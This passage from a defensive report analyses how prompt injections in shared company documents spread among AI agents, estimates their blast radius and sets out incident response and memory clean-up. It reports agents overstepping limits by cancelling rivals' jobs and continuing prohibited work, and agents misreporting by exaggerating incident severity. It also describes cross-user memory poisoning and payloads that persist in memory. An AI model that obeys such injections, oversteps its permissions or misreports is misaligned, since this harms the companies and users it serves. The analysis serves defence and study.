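In a loop, text that leaves a folder can come back to it. Suppose an agent in Finance reads the reporting agent's reports and writes a monthly summary into Projects. Deleting the contractor's original file would not end the attack, because the payload could return with the next summary. Muruaga's limit on delegated authority would not stop it either, since each session starts a new chain.

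Loops can also turn two small outbreaks into a growing one. *Compositional Threat Analysis* illustrates this with invented numbers for two groups of agents. Networked agents can write to shared places, while more isolated agents read some of what the networked ones produce:

| One hijacked agent in this group | Networked agents it hijacks | Isolated agents it hijacks |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
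| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Within either group alone, the reproduction number is below 1, so the attack would die out. But each group also infects the other. The largest eigenvalue of the table, treated as a matrix, is 1.092. This is the average growth factor per generation once the mix of the two groups has settled, and because it is above 1, the outbreak grows.

To see why, follow the attack round the loop. One hijacked networked agent leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 hijacks in its own group, including itself. Those four hijack 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 isolated agents, which become 1.6/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 2.9 as the attack spreads within that group. They in turn hijack 2.9 × 0.55 ≈ 1.6 new networked agents. Each trip round the loop therefore multiplies the number of hijacked agents by 1.6. In general, if a and d are the rates within the two groups and b and c are the rates between them, the outbreak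 grows when

bc > (1 − a)(1 − d).

A company could stop the growth by weakening one link. If isolated agents hijacked 0.30 networked agents each instead of 0.55, the multiplier would fall to about 0.9. The paper's example weakens all four links and lowers the eigenvalue to 0.381. Sending the monthly summary to a folder that only people read would break the loop completely, unless someone copied the text back.

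### Delegated access and shared accounts

A single hijack can expose more data when an agent runs under a shared service identity than when it uses access delegated by one user. Suppose 40 employees each have an assistant that can open only its user's mailbox. If a poisoned document hijacks two of the assistants, the attacker can read two mailboxes. If one service identity handles all 40 mailboxes, a single hijack exposes them all.

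Forty separate assistants with delegated access may also give the attacker 40 chances, each against a different set of permissions, while an agent with a service identity that opens the document once a night gives the attacker one chance each night. Delegated access is therefore more likely to lead to some damage in this case, although a disaster is more likely with the service identity.

Oversharing weakens the protection of delegated access. If all 40 employees can open the same customer database, one hijack is enough to expose it, and further hijacks add only each user's private data. A service identity can be safer if it belongs to one agent with one narrow job. For example, an account that can only read Projects and add one file a night to a reports folder can do less than almost any employee.

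Much of that advantage disappears when several agents share one account, because the account must have every permission that any of them needs. In the recruitment example, a shared account would let A send email and let B open the personnel records. Each agent could then have the whole lethal trifecta, unless its software withheld some of the tools. Keeping A's notes from B would no longer prevent the theft.

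Kanchi cites a real incident at Cline, which makes a programming tool with millions of users. An agent that sorted problem reports shared credentials with the system that publishes new versions of the software, although sorting reports did not require permission to publish anything. A prompt injection compromised the agent and led to the publication of an unauthorised software package.

Kanchi's own experiments involved no attacker. Pairs of agents worked on shared systems, and each agent was assigned only its own work but had permission to interfere with the other's. In one experiment, three models prepared software releases, and an agent could cancel its rival's jobs. No agent did so when its list of suggested actions left out cancelling, even though the tool was available. When the list included the action and its benefit, and the agents were competing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in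 all 52 runs. Two newer Claude models never interfered in 100 runs across several of Kanchi's tests.

An excess permission may therefore stay unused until something draws the agent's attention to it. A poisoned document could presumably do this too, though Kanchi deliberately left out prompt injection.

Kanchi also tested a program that refuses any action on work assigned to another agent. In a simulated queue of security incidents, it blocked every such action. It reduced the number of runs in which one agent's interference made the other miss an avoidable deadline from 15 of 40 to zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 14 of 40 to zero with DeepSeek V3.2. But some agents still exaggerated the severity of their own incidents to move ahead in the queue. The program allowed this because each agent was changing only its own record. Similarly, an agent that can edit only its own notes can still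 mislead every agent that reads them.

### One agent with many users

A single agent that serves many people can have the same weakness as a shared folder if it keeps one memory for all of them. Every user can write to that memory by talking to the agent, and what they write can affect its answers to everyone else.

In *MURMUR*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) call an attack on such an agent "cross-user poisoning". In their example, someone in a group chat asks the agent to add a link to all reminders. The agent treats this as a helpful rule, and another user later receives a reminder with the attacker's link. Patlan and colleagues carried out attacks like this on two real products, Continua and ElizaOS, using accounts they controlled. Continua put a malicious link in another user's reminder, and ElizaOS transferred cryptocurrency to another account.

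They then tested four models in simulated office, Slack and airline settings. The attack succeeded 85% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4, 69% against GPT-4.1, and 19% against the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano. A filter that checks the input for injections lowered the rate for Sonnet 4 only to 56%. Standard injections hidden in data the agents read succeeded less than 4% of the time in the office and Slack settings. Training had taught these models to distrust instructions in documents, but not to keep one user's instructions away from another user's task.

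The effects also continued after the attacker stopped sending messages. When five groups of users worked with the agent at once, most successful attacks affected at least four of the five tasks.

Patlan and colleagues tested a defence in which a small model sorts users into groups by task and the agent sees only the current group's history. On a permission graph, this cuts the edges between groups. No attack succeeded across groups in their tests, but the agent's completion rate on Slack tasks fell from 81% to 67%, partly because the small model sometimes put people in the wrong group. The defence also does not protect against an attacker in the same group as the victim.

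These attacks came from users' messages, so the success rates don't apply to poisoned documents. A document could cause similar harm if its payload got into the shared memory, where the agent might no longer treat it as outside text. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes how this could happen in CrewAI, a toolkit for building teams of agents. If one agent's tool returns malicious content, the shared memory can pass it to another agent. The paper analyzes how the toolkit works and doesn't report an actual attack.

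### Experiments on network shape

Researchers have also tested whether a network's overall shape affects how far something spreads, but mostly with agents that talk to each other directly rather than agents that share files.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents playing a game in which pairs try to choose the same word. Once everyone had settled on one word, the researchers added agents that always insisted on another, and measured what share of stubborn agents it took to change the whole population's choice. In a network with a few very well-connected hubs, the median share needed was 3% if the stubborn agents occupied the hubs, 16% if their positions were random, and 35% if they had the fewest connections. In a more even network, the corresponding figures were 6%, 13% and 15%.

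An attacker's position therefore matters most when connections are spread very unevenly, as they probably are in a company where everyone reads a few central documents. The percentages mean little for prompt injection, because the agents used fixed behaviour rules extracted from four language models, and their task was to choose a word rather than follow injected instructions.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested working teams of agents by planting a false but plausible notice about a change of data source and counting how many agents came to rely on it. In a chain, the error advanced one agent at a time. In a star, where a manager passes messages to the workers, it jumped to nearly every agent once the manager accepted it. Where all the agents could see each other's messages, it reached them within about three steps. Every agent eventually adopted the error in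 five of the six systems tested, including some that had agents assigned to review the work.

Xie and colleagues planted errors at different points in two star-shaped systems, each with a manager at the center. An error planted with the manager reached every agent. An error planted with a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one system and 15.9% in the other, because it could spread only if the manager accepted it. A shared folder occupies the same central position as the manager but doesn't filter what it passes on. The worker figures are therefore probably too low for a company where an outsider can write to a widely read folder.

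## Can the blast radius be estimated in advance?

A permission graph shows which harms a poisoned file could cause. To decide which folder to restrict first, a company also needs to know roughly how much harm to expect. It can estimate this before an attack, but one input, the chance that an agent obeys the file's instructions, is much less certain than the others.

### OpenAI's three measures

OpenAI suggests three measures for comparing agents. The reachable surface is everything an agent can access, every action it can take and every destination it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with enforced controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most serious thing the agent can do before it needs another independent decision, such as a person's approval.

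In OpenAI's example, an agent reads customer records and drafts replies for a person to approve. Its reachable surface is broad because it includes both the records and messages to outsiders. Approval reduces the effective blast radius but doesn't eliminate it. The maximum completed effect is a leak of customer records if the draft can load an image from an outside server, but it may be only a misleading draft if the agent has no such route.

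*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines blast radius as whatever one mistake or compromise can reach before a new authorisation decision, which resembles the maximum completed effect. This includes credentials, network routes and any service that will act for the agent. An agent that cannot delete a backup directly may still have an indirect way to get the same result, so a list of its permissions can understate what it can do.

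OpenAI advises security chiefs to rank their agents by effective blast radius and to consider it when judging an incident's severity. But each measure describes a single agent, and a shared file can reach many.

### Estimating the harm from one file

To estimate the harm from a poisoned file that is already in a folder, a company needs four things:

1. a list of the agents that can read the file;
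2. the chance that each agent reads it in a given period, e;
3. the chance that an agent obeys the payload once it has read it, a;
4. a list of what each agent could then misuse, after enforced controls.

The chance that agent i is hijacked is hᵢ = eᵢ × aᵢ. Adding these chances together gives the expected number of hijacked agents.

The company needs to find the union of what those agents can reach, which counts each item once even if several agents can reach it. Suppose an attack hijacks 30 assistants. Each can open 500 of its user's private files, and all of them can open the same 2,000 shared files. The attacker can reach 30 × 500 + 2,000 = 17,000 files. Adding up the assistants' access would give 30 × 2,500 = 75,000, because it would count every shared file 30 times.

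The same applies to expected harm. Let v(r) be the harm from misuse of a resource r, and let P(r) be the chance that at least one hijacked agent can reach it. Then

expected harm = Σ v(r) × P(r),

where the sum covers each resource once. If agents fail independently,

P(r) = 1 − Π (1 − hᵢ),

where the product covers every agent that can reach r.

Counting each resource once works well for theft, since an attacker gains little from stealing the same file twice, but less well when the damage comes from repetition. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a log entry containing an injection that makes an agent restart a service over and over. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline. For this kind of harm, the estimate has to include how many times an agent can act.

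### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 120 agents can read a poisoned file, each has a 25% chance of reading it in a given week, and 2% of readers obey. The expected number of hijacked agents is

120 × 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.6.

This average could come from frequent small incidents or rare large ones, depending on whether the agents fail together. If they fail independently, each has a 0.5% chance of being hijacked that week. The chance of at least one hijack is then 1 − 0.995¹²⁰, or about 45%, and an attack that succeeds will usually hijack only one or two agents. If the payload works on every reader or on none, the chance of any hijack is about 2%, but about 30 agents would be hijacked together.

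Real agents probably lie between these extremes, since the reruns of attacks from the Gray Swan competition showed failures that were linked but not perfectly. For an intermediate case, suppose that nine payloads in ten never work and the tenth works on a fifth of its readers. The average chance of obeying is still 2%. The table also shows the weekly exposure of a single resource, such as a customer database, when one agent can open it and when 40 can:

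| How the agents fail | Chance of any hijack | Average number hijacked, if any | Exposure if one agent has access | Exposure if 40 agents have access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 45% | 1.3 | 0.5% | 18% |
| Partly together | 10% | 6 | 0.5% | 9% |
| All or none | 2% | 30 | 0.5% | 2% |

If agents fail independently, giving 40 of them access to the database instead of one makes a breach about 36 times as likely. If all the agents that read the file fail together, a breach is only four times as likely, because the extra agents don't increase the chance that the payload works. Adding up the 40 risks of 0.5% gives 20%, which is nearly right for independent failures but ten times too high if the agents fail together.

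Independent failures are therefore worse when many agents can open the same database, because the attacker needs to hijack only one agent. Failing together is worse when the harm grows faster than the number of hijacked agents. For instance, a company can recover from one assistant that falsifies its user's records, but might struggle if 30 did so in the same week and no department had reliable figures to check against.

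Leaving the file in place also has a different effect depending on whether failures are independent or all-or-none. Suppose it stays for four weeks, and each agent has a new 25% chance of reading it each week. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one hijack rises from 45% after one week to 91% after four. If they are all-or-none, the chance stays at 2%, since a payload that doesn't work in the first week won't work in the fourth. But if the payload does work, about 82 agents will have read it after four weeks, compared with 30 after one.

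### Adding the copies

These figures cover only agents that read the original file. If hijacked agents copy the payload, each of them hijacks R others on average, and those hijack R others each. Starting from 0.6 hijacks, the expected total is

0.6 × (1 + R + R² + R³ + …) = 0.6 / (1 − R),

as long as R is below 1. With R = 0.5 the total doubles to 1.2. With R = 0.8 it is 3, and with R = 0.9 it is 6. An error of 0.1 in R therefore matters little when R is small and a great deal when R is close to 1.

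If R is 1 or more, the sum has no finite value, and the outbreak stops only when it runs out of agents to hijack or someone intervenes. A company can't assume its R is below 1, because the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* gave early values of R above 1, although the simulated attack relied on its own server. If R is below 1, the formula somewhat overstates the total in a small company, because some copies reach agents that the payload has already hijacked.

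R is also an average over payloads. If each payload works on either every agent or none, R is zero for most payloads and high for the few that work. A single average would hide the outbreaks the company most needs to plan for.

To account for copies, the company also has to list the agents that read any folder the first 120 can write to, and any resources those readers can misuse.

### Measuring the inputs

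The list of agents with access is the easiest input to get right, because the document store already holds the permissions. It can still be incomplete if another vendor's product has copied the file into its own store, or if nobody has recorded that an agent exists. OpenAI tells companies to keep an inventory of their agents that lists each agent's owner and the systems and data the agent can reach.

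Access logs show how often agents read a file. Microsoft records which files Copilot used for each answer, the identity of any agent involved, and whether it read, created or changed each file. The record also includes the file's sensitivity label, which helps in judging how much harm a leak would do. Microsoft creates these logs automatically for its own products if the customer has turned on auditing. For AI products from other companies, customers pay by the record.

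A company could use such logs to count how many different agents opened the most popular file in Projects last week. That count is a safer estimate than the average for all files, because an attacker can tune a new file to a common question, as Chang and colleagues did, or edit a file that is already popular.

Microsoft's logs also mark files in which its software detected an injection. These marks are useful as an alarm but not as a count of attacks, because a payload that gets past the scanner, like EchoLeak's, would presumably go unmarked. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* reports that Microsoft tells investigators to use the same logs to determine the blast radius after an incident. The logs don't include the full text of prompts and answers, so they can show that an agent opened a poisoned file but not whether it followed the injected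 instructions.

A harmless test document can measure how often agents read a shared file and how often they obey instructions in it. A company could write one that asks agents to do something visible but safe, and include a unique code so staff can trace where the text ends up. HOL's *Canary Commons* offers 100 ready-made test cases of this kind, 25 of them for documentation. They contain no real credentials or destructive commands, and any data they ask an agent to send would go to an address that cannot exist. HOL designed them for isolated test systems, where they can show whether an agent obeys but not how often employees' questions would retrieve the file. An agent may also treat a harmless request differently from a dangerous one.

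Even if agents ignore the instruction in all of 100 independent trials, the true rate at which they obey it could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At 3%, the worked example would have 0.9 hijacks a week, more than the original estimate. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a hijack, and a company would have to repeat them whenever the vendor changed the model.

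An agent's good behaviour in ordinary work is even weaker evidence. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested four model configurations on 20 scenarios. On normal tasks, the agents did something prohibited in 0% to 5% of cases. When the researchers gave them a record of work in which another model had already started the prohibited action, and told them to continue, the rate rose to between 40% and 95%. These rates don't apply to poisoned documents, because the text arrived as the agent's own unfinished work. But they show that an agent with a nearly perfect record can still be easily led to do something prohibited. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample of normal tasks is too small to measure very low rates. Zero failures in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 14%.

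Red-team tests, in which people or programs deliberately attack the agent, are the most relevant source for the chance that an agent obeys injected instructions, but their results depend heavily on the attacker. Du and colleagues tested a defence that checks each tool call against the user's request and against logs of similar tasks. On three benchmarks, no more than 1.4% of attacks succeeded. On a fourth, an automated attacker generated the attacks, and 16.5% succeeded. The fourth test also involved a newer model and different tasks, so the attacker may not explain the whole gap. Replacing the 2% in the worked example with 1.4% would give an expected 0.42 hijacks, and replacing it with 16.5% would give about 5.

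Tests can also show what a hijack leads to. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) ran 150 hijacking attempts against each of four open-source agents that analyse databases. It graded the results from BR0, where the system blocked the attack, to BR4, where the attack escaped onto the computer running the agent. Escapes were rare but could do the most damage, for example by scheduling the attacker's action to repeat. One system, DataInterpreter, blocked most of the attempts but also had the largest share of escapes, so its average result would understate the risk of the worst outcome.

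The estimate is a product of its inputs, so their uncertainties multiply too. Suppose the company knows the number of agents exactly, the chance of reading the file to within a factor of two, and the chance of obeying it to within a factor of ten. If the estimate is 0.6 hijacks, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.03 to 12.

### Published risk scores

A company might prefer to use existing scores. In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) used a system called AIRQ to rate 100 AI agents on how easily an attacker can compromise them, how much damage would follow and how good their defences are. They placed 11% of the agents in the best category, for highly exposed agents with strong defences, and 40% in the category for highly exposed agents with weak defences.

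The security company Adversa AI led the project, with contributors and reviewers from OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and other organisations. The company calls the rating "independent" in its press release, *AIRQ* (2026). It may be independent of the vendors it rated, but it sells security for AI agents and stands to gain if buyers think agents are unsafe. It has published its formulas and weights, so readers can check how it reached each score.

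These ratings are based on public documents, not on attacks against the agents. According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, an automated AI system collected the documents, scored each agent and checked the scores, and people reviewed the results it flagged. The headline of Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) nevertheless said that only 11% of agents "survive a single hostile document". The 11% is the share of agents in one category, and another 33% had equally high defence ratings but less exposure.

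The ratings are more useful as a guide to what vendors disclose. Neelou and colleagues found no public evidence for 83% of the credit they gave for defences. They also report that whether an agent can run tools explains 76% of the variation in blast radius. This is partly because running code is one of the six factors in their definition of blast radius, and it usually brings several of the others with it.

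AIRQ rates each factor from 0 to 4. Code execution and network access each count for 20% of the blast radius, while file access, credentials, autonomous action and access to live systems each count for 15%. The weighted average is scaled to a maximum of 10. None of the factors measures how sensitive the data is. An assistant that can read certain folders and email anyone without approval, but has no other powers, scores about 3.4 if it is rated 1 for files, 3 for network access and 4 for autonomous action. A finance director's assistant and an intern's would get the same score if both had these powers, although a hijack of the director's could do far more harm.

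The overall AIRQ score is even less suitable as an estimate of harm. It combines the attack surface A, the blast radius B and the defences D:

AIRQ score = B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5).

A higher score is supposed to be better, but the score rises in proportion to the blast radius. With A = 6 and D = 3, an agent with a blast radius of 4 scores about 2.8, which is critical risk on AIRQ's scale. If the blast radius alone doubles to 8, the agent scores 5.5, which is low risk. Adversa AI designed the score to reward agents for powerful abilities as well as for defending them. A company that wants to limit damage should use the blast radius rating and ignore the overall score.

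OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, scores individual flaws instead of products. Its system, AIVSS, starts from the flaw's ordinary severity score out of 10. It then adds part of the remaining distance to 10, according to ten features of the agent, such as autonomy, memory and interaction with other agents. Each feature counts as 0, 0.5 or 1. For a flaw with a severity of 7 in an agent whose features add up to 6, the increase is

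(10 − 7) × 6/10 × 0.97 = 1.7,

where 0.97 is the multiplier for an attack that researchers have demonstrated but criminals have not yet used. The result is 8.7, which assessors can reduce by up to a third if the company has good controls.

Interaction with other agents can add at most 0.3 points in this example, so the ten features barely reflect how many agents share a file. OWASP tells assessors to include damage to connected systems in the initial severity score, but they have to judge that damage themselves. It also warns against averaging the scores, because the gap between 5 and 6 doesn't represent the same difference in harm as the gap between 9 and 10. For the same reason, a company can't add up the scores of 120 agents to get a total blast radius.

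*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what an estimate needs because it rates a particular company's setup. An analyst starts from a harm, lists what an attacker would have to achieve, and rates the likelihood of every route to each of those goals as low, moderate or high. The analyst then rates each goal by its easiest route and the whole attack by its hardest goal, and combines that likelihood with the impact to get the risk rating.

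In an example from Van hamme and colleagues, a customer emails a support agent hidden instructions to steal other customers' records. This risk gets the highest rating, 9. Cutting off network access for the agent's commands leaves the rating at 9, because the agent can still send the records by email or in the address of an image. A list of approved recipients and a filter on the agent's output together reduce it to 3, even though the customer can still inject instructions. The ratings rest on expert judgement, and Van hamme and colleagues have applied the method only to a single agent. Because the rating is based on the easiest route of attack, one agent and 120 identical agents would presumably get the same rating.

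### Whether the chance of obeying can be known

Sceptics think that better measurement would not solve the problem. Shi and colleagues conclude from their proof about unpredictable agents that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance. In the proof, an agent has instructions to simulate another program and delete everything if that program ever finishes. Predicting whether the agent will delete anything means predicting whether the program will finish, and computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no method can do this for every program.

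This doesn't prove the sceptics' case, because it only rules out a method that gives a certain answer for every possible agent. A company only wants to know how often its own agents fail, and people routinely estimate the failure rates of complicated software without being able to predict each failure.

A better argument is that the chance of obeying depends on the attacker. Insurers can estimate how many houses will burn down next year because fires don't adapt to their targets, but an attacker can test payloads first and plant the file only when one works. If testing produced a payload that half of all readers obeyed, the worked example would give 15 hijacks a week instead of 0.6. Nasr and colleagues found a gap like this between fixed and adaptive attacks. On this view, the 2% rate depends as much on the attackers in the test as on the model, and it will be out of date as soon as better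 attackers appear.

Conventional network security partly avoids this difficulty because it has records of past attacks. *An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs* (2026) estimates the probability that an attacker reaches a device in a water treatment plant. It treats each step of an attack like a component that might fail, and multiplies the probabilities of the steps succeeding to get the probability that a whole path succeeds. The attacker needs only one path, so the probability of reaching the device is one minus the probability that every path fails. The probabilities for each step come from EPSS, a public system that predicts how likely attackers are to exploit a known software flaw.

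A new payload has no entry in a catalogue of known flaws, so the same method would need invented numbers. Also, as in the worked example, if every path runs through agents built on the same model, the paths don't fail independently, and combining them as though they did could give a badly wrong answer.

Estimates can help a company choose between two designs even if it doesn't know how likely an agent is to obey the injected instructions. In the worked example, halving the number of agents that can read the file halves the expected number of hijacks, whether 2% or 50% of the agents that read it obey. But some comparisons depend on whether agents fail together. Cutting the number of agents that can open the customer database from 40 to 20 lowers the chance that at least one of them is hijacked from about 18% to 10% if they fail independently, but leaves it at about 2% if they all fail together.

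### Worst-case reach

The main reply to the sceptics is to leave the chance of obeying out altogether. A company can assume that every agent obeys the payload and ask what the attacker could then reach:

1. List every agent that can read the poisoned file.
2. Add every folder, memory and message channel that those agents can write to.
3. Add every agent that can read any of these, and repeat until the list stops growing.
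4. Count each resource that any agent on the list could misuse, after enforced controls.

Muruaga's maximal blast radius is a worst case of this kind for a single chain of delegation. For a shared file, the company needs the union of the worst cases for all the agents on the list. This result changes only when someone alters a permission or a control, or adds an agent, so it stays the same when attackers improve or a vendor replaces the model. Software can recalculate it after each change.

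If most folders are open to most employees, a worst-case calculation can't show which file matters most, because almost any file leads to almost every resource. The result is much the same for a report that nobody has opened for years as for a travel policy that hundreds of assistants read each week, so a company that planned only for the worst case might spend its money protecting the old report.

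The calculation also assumes that the controls work. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, the sandbox in one of the four systems contained every attack, but attacks escaped from the other three. If a sandbox might fail, the company has to either count everything outside it as reachable or estimate how likely it is to fail. That estimate is probably easier to defend than an estimate of how likely an agent is to obey an injected instruction, because engineers can inspect the sandbox and fix the flaws they find.

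The worst case is a better guide than an estimated probability when the harm is irreversible, such as leaked medical records or large payments, because the company can't undo the damage if a low estimate turns out to be wrong. A rough probability is often enough to decide what to fix first among harms the company can reverse.

Firm limits on quantity can make the worst case smaller without removing an agent's access. Du and colleagues' system can read a limit from the user's request, such as no more than three emails, and block the fourth. It also has limits based on past behaviour, but when an agent exceeds one, the system asks it to reconsider and then raises the limit by half, so a persistent hijacked agent could continue. Only the firm limits belong in a worst-case calculation, and each applies to a single task. If all 120 agents in the worked example had a limit of three emails, an attacker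 who hijacked them all could still send 360.

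## Can an attack be stopped once it is in the files?

Someone may notice an odd email or a wrong figure, trace it to a poisoned document and start to respond. A worst-case estimate assumes that nobody does. How much harm the company can still prevent depends on how quickly it acts, what its logs recorded, and whether any data has already left its systems.

OpenAI divides the response to an agent incident into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. With a poisoned document, staff have to withdraw the file, find and suspend the agents that read it, find what those agents wrote, and clean the files and memories before restarting the agents.

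### Withdrawing the file

Suppose staff find the contractor's poisoned report in Projects 11 days after it arrived. They should remove it from the folder but keep a copy where no agent can read it, because they need the payload's wording to search for other copies. They also have to remove the report from the search index, which may hold its own copy of the text. Another vendor's synced connector may serve the old passage until its next sync, and an agent that has already retrieved the passage keeps it until the session ends.

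If the attacker edited a genuine file, deleting it would remove a document people need. Staff can instead find the first version that contained the payload and restore an earlier one.

### Finding the agents that read it

Staff can search Microsoft's Copilot log for every answer that used the contractor's report. According to Microsoft, the log can also record which model was used and whether a policy blocked access to the file. Knowing the model is useful because agents on the same model tend to share weaknesses.

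A missing audit entry does not prove that an agent never read the file. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a flaw, since fixed, that let Copilot use a SharePoint file without naming it in the audit record. Microsoft's audit records also expire after 180 days, or 365 days with an E5 licence, according to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026). If a payload goes unnoticed for longer than that, the company may be unable to tell which agents read it first.

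Staff can't tell from the basic log whether an agent obeyed the payload. But for Copilot Cowork, Microsoft captures prompts and responses and can display them in a separate compliance tool. Staff could use that text to distinguish an agent that summarised the contractor's report from one that obeyed the payload in it.

In Google Workspace, investigators should start with the log for Drive, Google's document store. Google (2024) announced that this log records an "item content accessed" event for each file that Gemini reads for a user. Gemini's own log is less useful here because the fields described in Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* include the user, the application and the type of action, but not the file. Patronum, which sells tools for managing Google Workspace, notes that Google keeps Drive's log for six months but shows only the last seven days by default. An investigator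 who kept the default would miss the first four days of the contractor's report.

A hijacked agent or an attacker may also have changed an agent's settings. Datadog, a monitoring company, found that some changes to agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio did not appear in the logs, although Microsoft's documentation said they would. Staff should compare each agent's current settings with a saved copy rather than rely on the log alone.

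### Suspending agents and revoking credentials

OpenAI warns that stopping an agent and revoking its credentials are separate operations. If staff stop the director's assistant, another service may still accept a token it issued earlier. Short-lived credentials reduce this problem because a forgotten token soon expires. If staff revoke the credential but leave the assistant running, it can continue any work that does not need the credential. They also have to cancel scheduled runs, or the reporting agent will start again that night.

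OpenAI advises revoking only as much access as is needed to contain the incident. This is difficult if several agents share an account, because revoking the account's access stops all of them. If each agent has its own identity, staff can suspend the director's AI assistant while the director keeps working.

Most of the suspended agents will probably not have followed the file's instructions. In the earlier worked example, about 30 agents read the file each week and only 2% followed them. Suspending all 30 for an afternoon is still reasonable, because nobody yet knows which ones did. OpenAI would let software take such steps automatically only if the company has approved them in advance and they have clear limits. It leaves ambiguous cases to people, and recommends practising the response before giving agents broad autonomy.

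### Finding what the agents wrote

Agents that read the original file may have copied the payload elsewhere. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph called Agent-BOM to trace such copies. Some of its nodes represent lasting things, such as models, tools and memories, and others represent moments in an agent's work, such as forming a goal or deciding on an action. The edges record what happened between them, such as an agent reading a memory, writing a file, sending a message or sharing a memory with another agent.

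An investigator starts from a suspicious node, follows the edges backwards to find where the content came from, and follows them forwards to find what it affected. From the contractor's report, the forward search would lead to the reporting agent's session, then to its report in Finance, and then to every agent that opened that report. This search follows only reads and writes that took place, so it should produce a much shorter list than the worst-case calculation, which follows every permission.

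Li and colleagues built the graph for OpenClaw and staged four attacks. In one, the attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent saved the rule, retrieved it in a later session and deleted the workspace. The graph connected the deletion to the original message. These cases show that the method can reconstruct an attack when the records are complete, but not how often it would wrongly implicate harmless activity.

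The graph needs detailed records of how the software assembled the model's input and what the agent read from and wrote to memory. If a product records only that an agent ran, part of the path is missing. The graph also can't show that an employee pasted a paragraph into a new memo, unless some other system recorded it.

Staff therefore have to search by content as well. Searching for the payload's exact wording is quick, but in the serverless version of the *Share-Borne AI Virus* experiment it would have missed at least a fifth of the infected files, because the copying instruction in those files did not survive word for word. Searching by meaning would catch more of them but also return harmless files that somebody has to read.

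### Cleaning memories

How easily a document gets into an agent's memory seems to depend on the agent and the attack. In preliminary tests, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (*Bad Memory*, 2026) found it difficult to get agents to overwrite their own trusted files using outside content. But *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) reports that a purpose-built attack put instructions into memory 66.9% of the time with Claude Code and 73.7% with OpenClaw. Giving the agent extra instructions as a defence prevented many of these writes but offered limited protection once the malicious instructions were in memory.

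*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could repair a poisoned memory. In one example, a supplier's PDF gives payment details valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the details without the expiry date, and in July it sends a payment to the wrong account. A good repair would remove this entry and keep the company's genuine notes about the supplier.

The researchers ran 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. Once an agent had saved the malicious content, they made two copies of its memory. They used one to see whether a later task led to harm, and the other to see how the agent responded to a general clean-up request that did not identify the bad entry.

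The malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases, and the attack caused the intended harm in 50.3% of all cases. When asked to clean up, agents removed or neutralised the content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but they kept all the legitimate memories in only 62.5% and did both in 56.1%. Agents deleted legitimate memories more often than they left malicious content in place. Security staff who already have the payload's text should do better, since they can tell the agent exactly what to remove.

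The results also varied widely between combinations of memory system and agent program. With a memory system called A-MEM, agents running in OpenClaw made a successful repair in about 90% of poisoned cases, averaged over three models. Agents running in Hermes, another agent program, repaired only 31% with the same memory system and models. A company therefore can't predict how well its own agents will clean up just from knowing which memory system they use.

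An agent that recognises a payload may still leave it in place. Gadgil and colleagues planted payloads directly in files that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use as memory, then ran two test sessions with an unrelated one between them. Claude Opus 4.7 did what the attacker wanted in 26.7% of the test sessions, but the payload was still in the files at the end of 96.7% of runs. In some of these runs, Opus warned the user and offered to delete the lines. Asking first is sensible, but if the user does nothing, a weaker model may obey them the next day.

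Other models did edit the files. GPT-5.2 removed an instruction to expose an SSH key in all ten runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in eight. But GPT-5.2 failed to detect a different payload, which called for a software package with known flaws, and moved it into the file that Codex loads at the start of every session, where it would have more influence. Someone should therefore check the result when an agent cleans its own memory.

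The payload can also survive in an agent's work. Claude Haiku 4.5 put the key-reading code into a new program in 60% of first sessions. It did so in every later session, apparently because the earlier program made the code look normal. Removing the instruction from memory would have left that program in place.

### Memories derived from other memories

Many agents store a record of each task automatically, so one poisoned entry can lead to others. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, added a payload to a single tool result and followed agents through later tasks with five memory systems. They distinguished entries written in the first session from entries that the system wrote or changed afterwards. The results for payloads tuned to each memory system, with agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, were as follows:

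| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the payload | Share of those in which later entries contained it | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93% | 63% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 31% | 37% | 9% |
| Letta | 72% | 54% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 72% | 46% | 21% |
| Memora | 93% | 52% | 30% |

Deleting only the first session's entries would often have left the payload in later ones. In 18% to 40% of the tasks that retrieved an untuned payload, later entries contained it.

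Waiting for the poisoned memory to fade is unreliable. In longer runs that mixed different kinds of work, agents using Letta still followed the injected instructions in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. The payload was much less effective when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, because it competed with them for retrieval. Agents then followed the instructions in no more than about 5% of later tasks, and those using Letta never did. But the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs with Memora.

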